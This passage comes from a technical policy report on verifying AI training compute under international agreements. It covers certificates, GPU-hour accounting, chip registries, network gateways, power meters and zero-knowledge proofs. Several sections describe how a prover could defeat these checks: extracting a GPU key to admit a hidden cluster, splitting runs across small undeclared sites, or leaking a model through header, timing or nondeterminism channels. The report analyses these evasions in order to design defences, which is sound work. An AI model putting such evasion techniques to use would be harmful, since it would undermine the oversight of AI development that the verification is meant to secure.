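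The verifier can also test whether the work was necessary. It could run one segment on a trusted cluster, with and without recomputation, and compare the times. If the faster version would have finished the whole run in 67.5 days instead of 90, the prover has to explain the extra 22.5 days. An honest prover might say that the model wouldn't have fit in memory without recomputation, which the verifier can check from the model's settings and the type of GPU.

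This test depends on knowing how fast an efficient program would run on the prover's cluster. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. They also discuss how to account for duplicated operations and suggest power meters as independent evidence of how heavily the chips were used.

The European Commission's margin of error is much too wide for this kind of accounting. Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%, which on a total of 3.1 × 10^26 is 9.3 × 10^25 in either direction. A prover could train a hidden model using nine times the EU's compute threshold and stay within that margin.

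### Whether a FLOP total is worth having

Some researchers think that states should aim for much more detailed evidence. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that a model's total training compute says little about whether a state has kept to the rules it is likely to agree to. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and gives several examples of such rules:

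- AI systems must reason in a form that humans can read.
- Developers must commit to every checkpoint, so that an independent body can check it later.
- A model must pass agreed tests before anyone uses it, even inside the company.
- Nobody may use AI for certain purposes, such as covert influence campaigns.

One can learn almost nothing about any of these from a run's total compute. Two runs could each take 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, yet only one might produce a model with readable reasoning. Preparing a model for a banned purpose might also take very little compute. Fine-tuning a dense trillion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.002% of the original run, which is smaller than any realistic margin of error.

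Cankaya therefore wants records that can identify every forward pass (each time a model processes an input), the hardware it ran on, and when it ran. A verifier could use these records to check many different rules and to calculate the total compute. Nobody can work out from the total alone what a model learned or how people used it.

EU law uses the total more modestly, to decide which models deserve closer attention. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It points out that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, and that outsiders may be able to check it without seeing the model. Evaluations have to wait until there is a model to test.

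A rough number is enough to tell whether a run of this size crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because disputes about number formats or idle time wouldn't change the answer. At 40% utilisation, the example cluster would pass the threshold in less than three days. To stay below it for all 90 days, the cluster's average utilisation would have to be under 1.3%.

However, the threshold is becoming a less reliable guide to what models can do. Erben and colleagues note that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, partly because developers now use more synthetic data and let models use more compute on each answer. More efficient algorithms can also produce the same capability with less compute. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy but considers a compute threshold the most suitable approach for now.

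Enforcement also differs between the two settings. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions aren't enough. A company that lied about its total compute would risk a large fine, so a documented estimate may be adequate for the EU. A rival state would have much less to fear from a regulator, so a treaty partner would want signed evidence for every input.

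Total compute matters most when the treaty limits compute itself, for instance to slow AI development. The verifier then has to know the total, even if it shows little about the model. But Baker and colleagues caution that even a verified limit of "fewer than X operations" may not achieve its purpose, and that states would need a separate analysis to find out whether it does.

Cankaya's criticism is right for most of the rules that rival states might want. But the detailed system is still a working draft, and developers can already estimate a run's total compute. A sensible agreement would use that total to decide which runs need close inspection, and rely on workload certificates and tests of the model to check everything else.

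## Checking that no compute was left out

Signed records are better at proving a minimum amount of compute than a maximum. If a developer produces accurate certificates for 3 × 10^26 FLOP of training, it did at least that much, and a lost certificate would only mean that it did more. A compute limit requires showing that the developer did at most a certain amount, and one missing certificate can make that claim false even if all the others are accurate.

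A verifier can check some rules with only part of this evidence. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that a company must run the model it claims to run, rather than a cheaper one. To check this, the verifier only has to examine the declared work. A limit on how many chips a state may own requires a search for hidden chips, but no records of what the chips did. A limit on training compute requires both the search and the records.

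### What "at most" depends on

Suppose a developer says that one model took at most X operations. Signed records support this only if five premises are all true:

| Premise | What attestation can support |
|---|---|
| The recorded work adds up to no more than X | Most of the inputs to the sum |
| Every job on the listed chips has a record | Some of it, if the chips can reveal a missing certificate |
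| Every relevant chip at the site is on the list | Little; attested chips can refuse unlisted ones, but a separate group of unlisted chips sends no reports |
| No chips at other sites contributed | Nothing about a site that gives no evidence |
| Earlier models and generated data brought in no uncounted compute | The identity of the starting checkpoint, and its history if it has certificates of its own |

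Strong evidence for one premise can't make up for weak evidence for another, because a prover will cheat where the verifier is least likely to notice. If the checks at known sites would catch 99% of violations but the search for hidden sites would catch only 30%, the prover will use a hidden site. Baker and colleagues add that a prover could also split a violation between a known site and a hidden one, so that the unrecorded work at each is too small to attract attention.

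### Four ways to expose a missing certificate

Baker and colleagues propose four ways to detect that a listed chip did work without a certificate. All four need secure boot on the AI chips and CPUs, and the prover must not be able to turn it off unnoticed. Current GPU reports can't reveal a missing certificate.

The system software adds one to a counter on the chip whenever it starts a certificate. If it waited until the certificate was finished, a prover could avoid the count by cutting the power just before then. The counter needs permanent storage that can only count upwards, such as a set of fuses that the chip burns one at a time. The verifier sends a nonce and receives the signed count.

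Suppose the 90-day example run has 7,200 segments, averaging 18 minutes each. If a server's count is 7,200 but the prover delivers only 7,140 of that server's certificates, the missing 60 cover about 18 hours. If certificates for the same 60 segments are missing for every server, they cover 0.8% of the run, or 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The chip can keep its certificates in ordinary memory, with no special storage, if it never loses power. It must be able to show this, for example with the uptime record or the verifier's password. After a power loss, the uptime would be short or the password would be gone, and the certificates from before the restart would be missing.

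Honest crashes look the same, and the example cluster has up to 80 interruptions a day, so the prover should deliver certificates often. If it delivers them hourly and each interruption wipes one server's memory, the run loses records for at most 57,600 GPU-hours, or 0.03% of the total.

Each certificate records how many GPU-hours the work took, and the verifier compares the total with the hours for which the known chips were available. Any shortfall is the number of GPU-hours without a certificate. This check requires the verifier to know how many chips there are, and the chips need a clock that the prover can't manipulate. The verifier also has to rule out overclocking, which fits more work into each recorded hour.

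*Licences that lapse.* The chip regularly sends its certificates to the verifier. If no signed confirmation arrives in time, the chip loses some of its functions and slows down or stops. This requires a reliable timer and firmware that can restrict the chip. With a 24-hour licence, a prover that stopped delivering certificates could do at most 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP of unrecorded work on 5,000 GPUs before the licences lapsed. However, a prover could deliver most certificates and withhold one, so each delivery should include the chip's count.

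Licences also let the verifier shut down the prover's cluster, which few states would accept. Baker and colleagues suggest that a small group of the prover's own chips could approve the licences while the verifier monitors all communication with those chips. The verifier would then know about every licence but couldn't refuse one.

The best combination of checks is the count and GPU-hour accounting. Only approved software adds to the count, so if a chip ran something else for a day, its count would still be consistent, but the accounting would show that a day was missing.

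### Balancing the GPU-hours at one site

The example cluster's 100,000 GPUs have 216 million GPU-hours available in 90 days. The verifier's accounts might look like this:

| Use | GPU-hours | Share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 172.8 million | 80% | Workload certificates |
| Evaluations and other declared jobs | 10.8 million | 5% | Workload certificates |
| Restarts and repairs | 21.6 million | 10% | Roster changes and operator's logs |
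| Unexplained | 10.8 million | 5% | None |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes the aim as showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. In this example, the prover has failed to show that. The unexplained hours equal 5,000 GPUs running for the whole 90 days, or the entire cluster running for four and a half days. At the cluster's average rate, they could produce about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 5% of the run's 3.1 × 10^26 and above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

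An extra 5% of compute is enough to train a second model that the European Commission would expect to be told about. It would hardly matter if it went into the declared model, which is already far above the threshold.

Idle time is the hardest to account for, because a prover who has withheld a certificate can claim that the chips were doing nothing. The version of accounting that Baker and colleagues describe works best if the prover claims that its chips ran almost continuously. For clusters that were idle more often, the system software could sign a record of idle periods, and a power meter could independently check it.

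The cluster may also do work unrelated to AI, such as physics simulations. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover could move this work to CPUs, or save checkpoints so that the verifier can re-run parts of it. They also recommend checking whether the claimed work makes sense for the organisation. For example, the verifier should be suspicious if an AI company claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

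If the cluster answers customers' requests, the verifier can re-run a random sample of them. To protect privacy, Baker and colleagues consider exempting small customers, who would instead state that their use was compliant. But these customers might not notice if their answers came from a smaller model than the provider claimed. If the provider declared a model with 100 billion active parameters but used one with 50 billion, half of the declared compute would be free for something else.

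### When an honest prover can't balance the accounts

The GPU-hours in a certificate show how long a job took, not how long it needed to take. A prover could run the declared program slowly and use the spare capacity for a hidden job. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest giving credit only for the hours that an efficient program would need:

GPU-hours credited = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × achievable utilisation).

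This makes the result very sensitive to the verifier's estimate of achievable utilisation. Suppose the declared run really did take all 216 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, but the verifier believes a good engineering team would have reached 45%. The verifier then calculates that the run needed only 192 million GPU-hours, so 11% of the cluster's time appears unaccounted for. This false gap stays below 10^25 FLOP only if the verifier's estimate is no more than about 1.3 percentage points too high.

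Such precision will be hard to achieve. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the program. Results from similar jobs on similar clusters give a rough estimate, and a detailed model of the hardware could improve it. Baker and colleagues also suggest that the verifier could help an honest prover reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps for a fee, since the prover would save money. Rival states might object to teaching a competitor to train models faster.

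The verifier should therefore ask the prover to explain a gap before accusing it of anything. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with this request and escalating in steps. The verifier next investigates the servers or staff involved, for example by re-running more segments. If this doesn't settle the matter, it can ask for more intrusive access or, in extreme cases, demand that the prover turn off the cluster. The parties might also impose partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a prover can't build up a large violation from many small gaps.

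### How accurate a compute limit has to be

The size of the smallest violation that matters determines how many unexplained chips or hours the verifier can tolerate. At the example cluster's rate, the figures are as follows:

| Hidden work | GPUs needed for 90 days | GPUs needed for a year | Share of the example cluster's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 800 | 3.2% |
| 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 5,000 | 1,200 | 5% |
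| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 7,900 | 32% |

Even these figures understate how much a hidden job could compute, because it might use the chips more efficiently than the declared job did. If it used 8-bit numbers and ran at 40% of the chips' higher peak speed for that format, the unexplained 5% of GPU-hours would be enough for 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. To rule out a hidden job of 10^25 FLOP, the verifier would have to account for all but 1.6% of the GPU-hours.

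The verifier also has to account for violations that combine several small gaps. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for half the prohibited amount at each stage. To rule out a total of 10^25 FLOP at the ordinary rate, the verifier would accept at most 5 × 10^24 FLOP from gaps at the known site (1.6% of its work) and the same amount from undeclared chips (1,600 GPUs for 90 days).

A state with more compute is harder to check. If it had ten clusters of this size, 10^25 FLOP would be only 0.32% of their combined work. Because algorithms keep improving, a fixed limit on capability would also require increasingly accurate accounts of compute. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could maintain such a limit indefinitely, and think verification should focus on the most advanced models.

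For a cluster like the one in the example, 10^26 FLOP is a realistic limit to verify. It leaves room for the kind of error in estimated utilisation that left 11% of an honest cluster's time unaccounted for. To verify a limit of 10^25 FLOP, which doesn't leave that room, a verifier would need better evidence than GPU-hours and estimated utilisation.

### Hidden chips beyond the cluster

Even a perfect account of one cluster's compute can't show whether there is a second cluster in the same building. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from nuclear inspectors, who check a facility's design and visit it during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms. A data centre would need the same check, since attestation from known GPUs can't reveal others hidden elsewhere in the building.

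Aarne and Petrie describe "limited negative claims" about a single data centre. If chips with their proposed extra processor produce verifiable statements about nearly all the significant jobs at the site, the developer can credibly claim that no significant prohibited job ran there.

Aarne and Petrie extend this argument to released models. If a verifier can match every model a developer has released to a recorded run, none of those models came from a hidden run. They also suggest that companies may have little reason to pay for an expensive model they can't release. This is weak reassurance for frontier AI, because a developer can profit from a model without selling access to it. For example, Baker and colleagues mention that a developer could use a secret model for its own AI research.

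Neither argument covers data centres without such chips. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states might therefore continue an AI race in secret, even if the records from their declared sites are complete.

### One run at several smaller sites

A prover could spread hidden compute across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Without restrictions, developers would probably keep using a few big data centres, but a state that wanted to hide a run would have good reason to split it up. At the example cluster's rate, one such site could do about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and seven could exceed 10^26. A rule that exempted sites with fewer than 10,000 GPUs would miss all of them.

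If all the sites are declared, a verifier can use their certificates to detect that they worked together. Gradients from the other sites change each site's model, so a verifier who re-ran a segment using only one site's data would get a different ending checkpoint, and the prover would have to explain where the missing contribution came from. The verifier should then add up the compute across all the sites, even if different companies own them. The verifier has no segments to re-run from an undeclared site.

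Scher and Thiergart propose restricting the connections between groups of chips instead. For example, 128 GPUs could have fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. That link could carry text to customers but would be too slow for exchanging gradients.

Suppose 128 GPUs generate 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each. Sending those tokens takes 0.4 MB per second, so a link that carries 1 MB per second is more than enough. Sending 2 TB of gradients for a trillion-parameter model over the same link would take 23 days. Without other GPUs, the 128 would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP at the example rate.

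Inspectors could check this restriction without seeing any code. But it suits only chips that the prover uses to run finished models, and it would be less effective if developers found ways to train with much less communication between groups. The verifier would also have to make sure that nobody added a faster cable later.

### Compute inherited from earlier models

A model's total compute can include an earlier run that its developer never mentions. Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP of training, with accurate certificates and no missing GPU-hours. If training started from an older model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the total under the EU's rule is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

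The certificate for the first segment contains a hash of the starting checkpoint. If the developer says training began with random weights, it can reveal the random seed, and the verifier can generate the same weights and compare the hashes. If training began with an existing model, the verifier has to follow that model's certificates back to random weights and add up the compute from every stage. Baker and colleagues include a similar requirement in their tests for running models: any model in large-scale use must have a declared training history.

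Many of these histories will be incomplete. A developer might start from an open model that another company trained years before workload certificates existed. The verifier then has to estimate that model's compute from its size and training data, and should use the high end of the range because it needs an upper bound. If nobody knows how much data the older model was trained on, the verifier can't set a maximum for the new model's total compute.

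Generated training data raises the same problem. A data commitment fixes the text but doesn't show which model wrote it or how many drafts the developer discarded. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for the program that produced the data. To total the compute, the verifier also needs the certificates from running that program, including those for discarded drafts if the rule counts them. Otherwise, the developer could generate training data for a declared run on a hidden cluster and leave that compute out of the total.

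### What chip registries add

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Hidden buildings may be hard to detect, and distributed training allows a run to be split across many small sites, but only a narrow supply chain can produce the chips. Inspectors could begin with the known data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

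In Aarne and Petrie's version, a registry would record AI chips, data centres, chip factories and some of the factories' equipment. Inspectors would check a random sample of each. Checks at the factories matter because inspectors can't notice that a chip has gone missing if it was never registered.

For existing chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest a census based on manufacturers' records and any government registries. They expect it to achieve high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies own most of these chips. But even high coverage may not be enough. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. The 3,200 GPUs that could do 10^25 FLOP in 90 days are about 0.2% of that one year's shipments.

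Custody records would track each chip from the factory to its destruction. Aarne and Petrie propose tamper-evident packaging for shipments and trusted facilities that destroy failed devices. Chips with the extra processor could also log when they are on or off, and the owner would have to explain any period without power. This would make it harder to switch a chip off, tamper with it and put it back.

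A chip could also help prove where it is by replying to servers at known locations. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond must be within about 100 km of the server, since the signal has to travel there and back. Scher and Thiergart point out that this works only while the chip's private key is secret. Somebody who extracted the key could put it in a different computer near the server and move the chip elsewhere.

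Random inspections are good at finding large diversions of registered chips. If 3,200 of the example cluster's GPUs had left the building, an inspector who looked for about 140 randomly chosen GPUs would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. To have the same chance of detecting 3,200 missing chips among 1.5 million across a whole country, the inspector would need a sample of about 2,200.

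Chips can disappear for innocent reasons, so a missing chip doesn't prove diversion. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could divert chips to a secret data centre and blame ordinary losses. If 0.5% of 1.5 million chips disappeared innocently, that would be 7,500 GPUs, more than twice the number needed for 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. A state could also invent hardware failures, and removing 400 working servers this way would supply 3,200 GPUs. A strict rule that failed chips must be returned or destroyed would therefore do more to account for all the compute than attesting the remaining chips again.

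Gaming GPUs could also supply uncounted compute. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end ones have the computing power of 33 H100s, so almost 10,000 could in theory match 3,200 H100s. Connecting that many for training would be difficult, and Aarne and Petrie think inspectors and intelligence agencies would notice a state or large company trying to do it. Aarne and Petrie would exempt consumer chips from the registry, which is sensible for a limit of 10^26 FLOP but harder to justify for one of 10^25.

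Attestation can't detect a chip that no registry lists and no verifier contacts. Registries can't rule out hidden chips either if a government makes its companies falsify their records. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could prove that a state has no secret data centre. They think a census could reduce the unaccounted compute to roughly what somebody could assemble from consumer chips. A developer who claims "at most X" should therefore add that amount to the total and say how complete the registry is.

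## What to do when the chips themselves are not trusted

Even a complete and correct registry of chips is of little use if the prover can forge the chips' signatures. Anyone who extracts a GPU's secret key can sign false reports that pass every check.

Commercial confidential computing is designed to protect against a cloud operator. A prover in a treaty can also take the machines apart in private, possibly with help from a government's engineers. Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies. The verifier is a similar group and may try to use the checks to steal the prover's models, so verification has to protect each side from the other.

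### One stolen key can admit a hidden cluster

One stolen key can let the prover hide many GPUs, even in a cluster where each of 100,000 GPUs has its own key. Suppose the prover extracts the key of a GPU on the roster, unplugs that GPU and copies the key to an ordinary computer. The computer can then answer nonces as if it were the GPU and take its place in the gradient exchange. The other machines check only its certificate, so it can add up gradients from any number of hidden GPUs and pass on the sum.

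A stolen key from higher up the certificate chain would let the prover certify GPUs that don't exist. A roster of known public keys would exclude these fakes, unless the prover created them before the two sides agreed on the roster.

A design flaw can affect every chip of that design, since they all have the same circuits and permanent startup code. NVIDIA can replace faulty firmware but not code fixed in the silicon. Security researchers have repeatedly broken commercial confidential-computing products, sometimes by using physical access to extract signing keys.

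Revocation helps only after someone discovers the problem, and a prover who has stolen a key won't disclose the theft. The verifier can keep its own list of rejected keys so that it doesn't depend on NVIDIA to revoke them. But if every GPU has the same flaw, rejecting their keys could disqualify the whole cluster, as could revoking the GPU model's certificate.

### Why it is so hard to vouch for a chip

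Baker and colleagues think that security features on the chip could eventually give the most accurate evidence. But they consider the current security problems severe, partly because states may not trust the companies that supply the chips. They list scanning a finished chip to confirm that it matches its published design as an unsolved problem.

One proposal is to develop open, heavily vetted designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing, which chip-makers would then have to adopt. This would help secure future chips, but states might have to replace insecure ones already in use. Replacing 4 million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

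Cankaya doubts that rival states can ever agree to trust a complex chip. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, and the change was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also points out that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

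Cankaya proposes guarding the site instead, on the assumption that the chips may be untrustworthy. Guards, cameras and sensors continuously monitor the perimeter, the cables of the verifier's equipment, and everyone who enters. Inspectors also examine random samples of the simpler components. Even after an inspection, neither side relies on a chip that the other side made.

Inspectors could also send some GPUs to a laboratory. As with signed reports, a random sample of 460 is very likely to include an altered GPU if 1% of the example cluster's 100,000 have been altered. A thorough examination might destroy the chips, but 460 GPUs at $30,000 each cost about $14 million, or 0.5% of the price of all 100,000. The weakness is that the laboratory has to recognise the alteration.

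Imperfect checks can still deter a prover who wants to cheat in secret. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography, which says that cheating doesn't pay if

probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

If a violation is worth $10 billion to a state and exposure would cost it $100 billion, any chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter it. If each monthly inspection has an independent 10% chance of finding the violation, a state that cheats for a year has a 72% chance of being caught. However, a state could rehearse its attack on a copy of the monitoring equipment and wait to launch it until it works reliably.

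### A gateway that fingerprints all traffic

A network tap, a separate device that records or fingerprints the data on a link, provides evidence that doesn't depend on the prover's chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway for every link between a data centre and the outside world. It handles outgoing traffic in five steps:

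1. *Clean the headers.* Packets contain fields that the sender can choose freely. One of them, the port number, could carry about 15 bits of hidden message per connection. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. To generate each number, the prover and the verifier both commit to a value before revealing it, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
2. *Fix the timing.* The gaps between packets could also carry a message, so the gateway holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
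3. *Hash the contents.* A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the contents of each group of packets. The verifier receives only the hashes.
4. *Copy the hashes to the prover.* An optical splitter, made of fused glass fibres, sends the prover the same light signal that goes towards the verifier. The prover recomputes the hashes to confirm that no other data is leaving.
5. *Re-time the hashes.* The prover's equipment forwards the hashes on its own schedule, so that the verifier's processor can't leak secrets through their timing. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the prover hasn't changed them.

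Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover has to supply the original data for those hashes to a secured on-site computer, which checks that the data matches the hashes and the declared work.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage for a cluster of 100,000 Hopper GPUs that answers customers' requests at full speed. Each GPU produces 2,000 tokens per second, and each token leaves in its own 200-byte message, so the cluster sends 40 GB per second. A year of this traffic takes up 1,260 PB. The prover could store it on 45,000 hard disks for about €22.5 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier's hashes would take up another 200 PB.

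These estimates are deliberately high. Putting more tokens in each message and hashing larger groups of packets could reduce the storage needed by several orders of magnitude. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration gateway, and that the parts would cost less than the team's time.

### What a gateway misses during training

A training run sends far less data across the site's boundary. In the trillion-parameter example, the 52 trillion training tokens take up about 208 TB at four bytes each, which fits on eight 28 TB disks, and the finished weights take up 2 TB. A gateway would be cheap to run for such a cluster and would prevent GPUs at another site from secretly exchanging gradients with it over the network.

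But the gateway can't show what happened inside the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues designed it to stop a prover from sending out the results of hidden work, which doesn't directly prevent the work itself. The prover could train a secret model, keep it on site, and perhaps benefit from it by sending out only short messages.

The risk is greater if the cluster also serves customers. Small random differences in the GPUs' calculations can change a model's answers, and a prover could hide data in those changes. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 GPUs working at full speed could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. If the prover made its answers exactly reproducible, the verifier could detect these changes by recomputing a sample of the answers.

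To observe the training itself, the verifier needs taps on the links between GPUs. Each of the example cluster's 100,000 GPUs sends about 56 GB of gradients between racks per iteration. The total is 5.6 PB, which would fill 200 of the disks every ten seconds. The prover can't store that much data for 90 days, so either it would have to regenerate the traffic when challenged, or the taps could record a small random sample.

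### Checking the evidence without a trusted computer

In Cankaya's wider system, the verifier's challenges go to a small audit room inside the prover's site, perhaps only three racks. The room holds at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They all receive the same data and re-run the declared work. A result leaves the room only if they all agree.

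Re-running AI work requires fast chips that neither side can fully trust, so each system has a small, simple computer that controls a fast one. The simple computer sends the fast one the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed answer, so that a sabotaged GPU can't copy it. The simple computer then compares the claimed answer with the fast computer's answer.

The verifier's system could still leak information by deliberately disagreeing with the others, since even a blocked result reveals one bit. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree on a maximum number of faults and investigate if the equipment exceeds it.

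Cankaya wants the monitoring system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 GPUs at $30,000 each, that means less than $300 million, and ideally less than $30 million. Nobody knows the design's full cost yet. The high estimate for the gateway's storage would use up most of the $30 million, although a cluster used only for training would need far less storage.

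Many of the parts exist, but the complete system does not:

| Part | What engineers have built |
|---|---|
| Optical splitters | Commercial products |
| Network taps | Commercial products; Frankfurt's stock exchange used 60 devices to record its traffic |
| Equipment that cleans headers and timing | A research version on a programmable network switch; none yet in the simpler, fixed circuits that Cankaya wants |
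| Complete gateway | A software simulation at 39 megabits per second |
| Taps on the fastest links between GPUs | Still a research question; the engineering firm Amodo Design is studying optical splitting at these speeds |
| Audit room | A design that mostly uses off-the-shelf parts |

The simulation runs about 8,000 times slower than the 40 GB per second in the storage estimate. Faster hardware should close most of that gap, because commercial chips can already hash data at that speed. It will be harder to show that the whole system withstands an attack by a state, so the next step should be a small working gateway that independent experts try to defeat.

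### Power meters and memory tests

Power meters are simpler to install than taps and don't reveal the model or its data. Baker and colleagues would use them to estimate a site's total computing. The verifier would compare that estimate with the declared jobs and re-run samples of those jobs on separately secured machines.

Suppose the prover declares 5,000 GPUs idle but uses them for a secret project. At 700 watts each, they would draw 3.5 megawatts, so the cluster would use 3.5 megawatts more than expected, minus the power those GPUs normally draw when idle. All 100,000 GPUs in the cluster would draw 70 megawatts at full load, so the discrepancy is at most 5% of that. The verifier could detect it only if the meters and its estimate of the declared jobs' power use were both accurate to within a few per cent. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate as an open research problem.

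A power meter is much better at detecting when a prover falsely claims its chips are idle than when it lies about what work they are doing. If the prover replaces part of a declared job with a secret one that draws the same power, the reading doesn't change.

A hidden job also needs somewhere to store its model. Cankaya suggests filling a machine's memory with random data from the verifier, then asking for randomly chosen pieces of it under a strict deadline. A machine can read its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. A prover who moved the random data elsewhere to make room for the hidden model would answer too slowly.

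Filling the working memory of a group of connected servers this way takes tens of minutes, and filling their built-in solid-state drives takes hours. Doing this before a run starts would be reasonable, but repeating it every hour would be too disruptive. Amodo Design has done early experiments with wiping memory. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

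### Encrypted links hide data from the taps

Encryption between GPUs keeps out hidden chips, but it also prevents a tap from reading the traffic. The tap can still hash the encrypted data, but re-running the training will reproduce the hash only if the prover has kept the keys and initialisation vectors.

**Tapping after decryption** is the simplest solution at the edge of a site. Cankaya and colleagues place their gateway behind the equipment that decrypts incoming traffic. This doesn't work for encrypted NVLink because the GPUs decrypt the data internally, so no wire carries it in plaintext. If the network cards encrypt the traffic between racks, plaintext may cross the connection between each card and its host, but the verifier would need a tap inside every server.

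**Hashing the encrypted data and keeping the keys** avoids moving the tap. The prover stores the session keys and gives them to the audit room when the verifier challenges a hash. Cankaya and colleagues warn that a prover who can choose its own keys could hide messages in them, and suggest that the two sides generate the keys together. The prover should also commit to each key at the start of the session. Otherwise it could construct an AES-GCM ciphertext that decrypts to the real text with one key and to an innocent text with another.

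For links between GPUs, this approach requires the chips to release their keys to the audit room. Confidential computing exists to keep such keys secret, so NVIDIA would have to design a safe way to release them. The verifier would also have to confirm that the GPUs had released the real keys.

If the verifier doesn't trust the chips, the best choice is **turning off link encryption at a guarded site**. The authentication tags on encrypted links prove little if the prover can extract the keys, but guards and inspectors can check that no unlisted machine is connected. With encryption off, the taps can read the gradients and hash them directly. This would suit a developer that owns its data centre better than one that rents GPUs and needs protection from the operator.

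### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A developer could in principle use one to prove that it followed a declared training procedure while keeping its model and data secret. The verifier would check the proof mathematically, so the GPUs that produced it wouldn't need to be trustworthy.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a way to do this for frontier models. They cite an earlier estimate that proofs would add about 500,000 times the cost of training. Their June 2026 proposal is much cheaper because it proves only small, randomly chosen parts of the calculation:

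1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes that fix the training procedure, the data and the initial weights.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer of the model at every step. Network taps separately hash the traffic between servers.
3. The verifier randomly chooses a step and some of its results, after the developer can no longer change the hashes.
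4. The developer repeats the relevant calculation and produces a proof that the chosen results are correct and match the earlier hashes.

To check one large multiplication, the verifier samples 4,605 of the resulting numbers. If 1% of all the results are wrong, the chance that the sample misses every error is 0.99^4,605, or about 10^−20.

The protection is much weaker across a whole run. If 1% of the training steps are false, checking 1,000 random steps has a 99.996% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one step in 100,000 is false, that chance falls to about 1%. The method is therefore better for finding large amounts of undeclared training than for finding a single poisoned batch of data.

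The proof works only if the GPUs produce bit-for-bit identical results every time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that meeting this requirement slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with sequences of 8,192. Their tests left out tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs split each layer's calculations and exchange the results. For large exchanges of this kind inside a server, existing bit-exact methods lose 64 to 89% of the bandwidth.

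The proposal depends on a network tap that records traffic accurately. Without independent records, a developer could publish consistent hashes for a training run that never took place. The proposal doesn't solve the problem of a developer who controls the tap. It also allows an attested network card to replace the tap for early use, which would bring back the need to trust a chip.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate a total overhead of about 2 to 10% for a model the size of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For a $100 million run, they budget about $326,000 for proofs. This covers thousands of small checks but only ten proofs of complete training steps, at about $14,000 each.

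The headline estimate applies only to a fairly light audit, and more thorough checking would cost much more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that 500 to 1,000 random challenges would cost $7 million to $14 million in the worst case. With the other costs, the total comes to about 9 to 24% of the training budget.

Verifying a limit on total compute takes fewer proofs. A tap can count the gradient exchanges, and the count will be too high if the developer trained for more steps than it declared. The verifier can also open random pieces of training data to see whether they belong to the declared dataset. If the developer used twice as much data as it declared, seven random checks would have a 99% chance of revealing it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

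Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to change the weights, for a complete language model in its original number format. They would regard a proof for a model with a million parameters as a milestone, though Llama 3.1 405B is 405,000 times larger. They say a fundamental obstacle here would force them to redesign the protocol.

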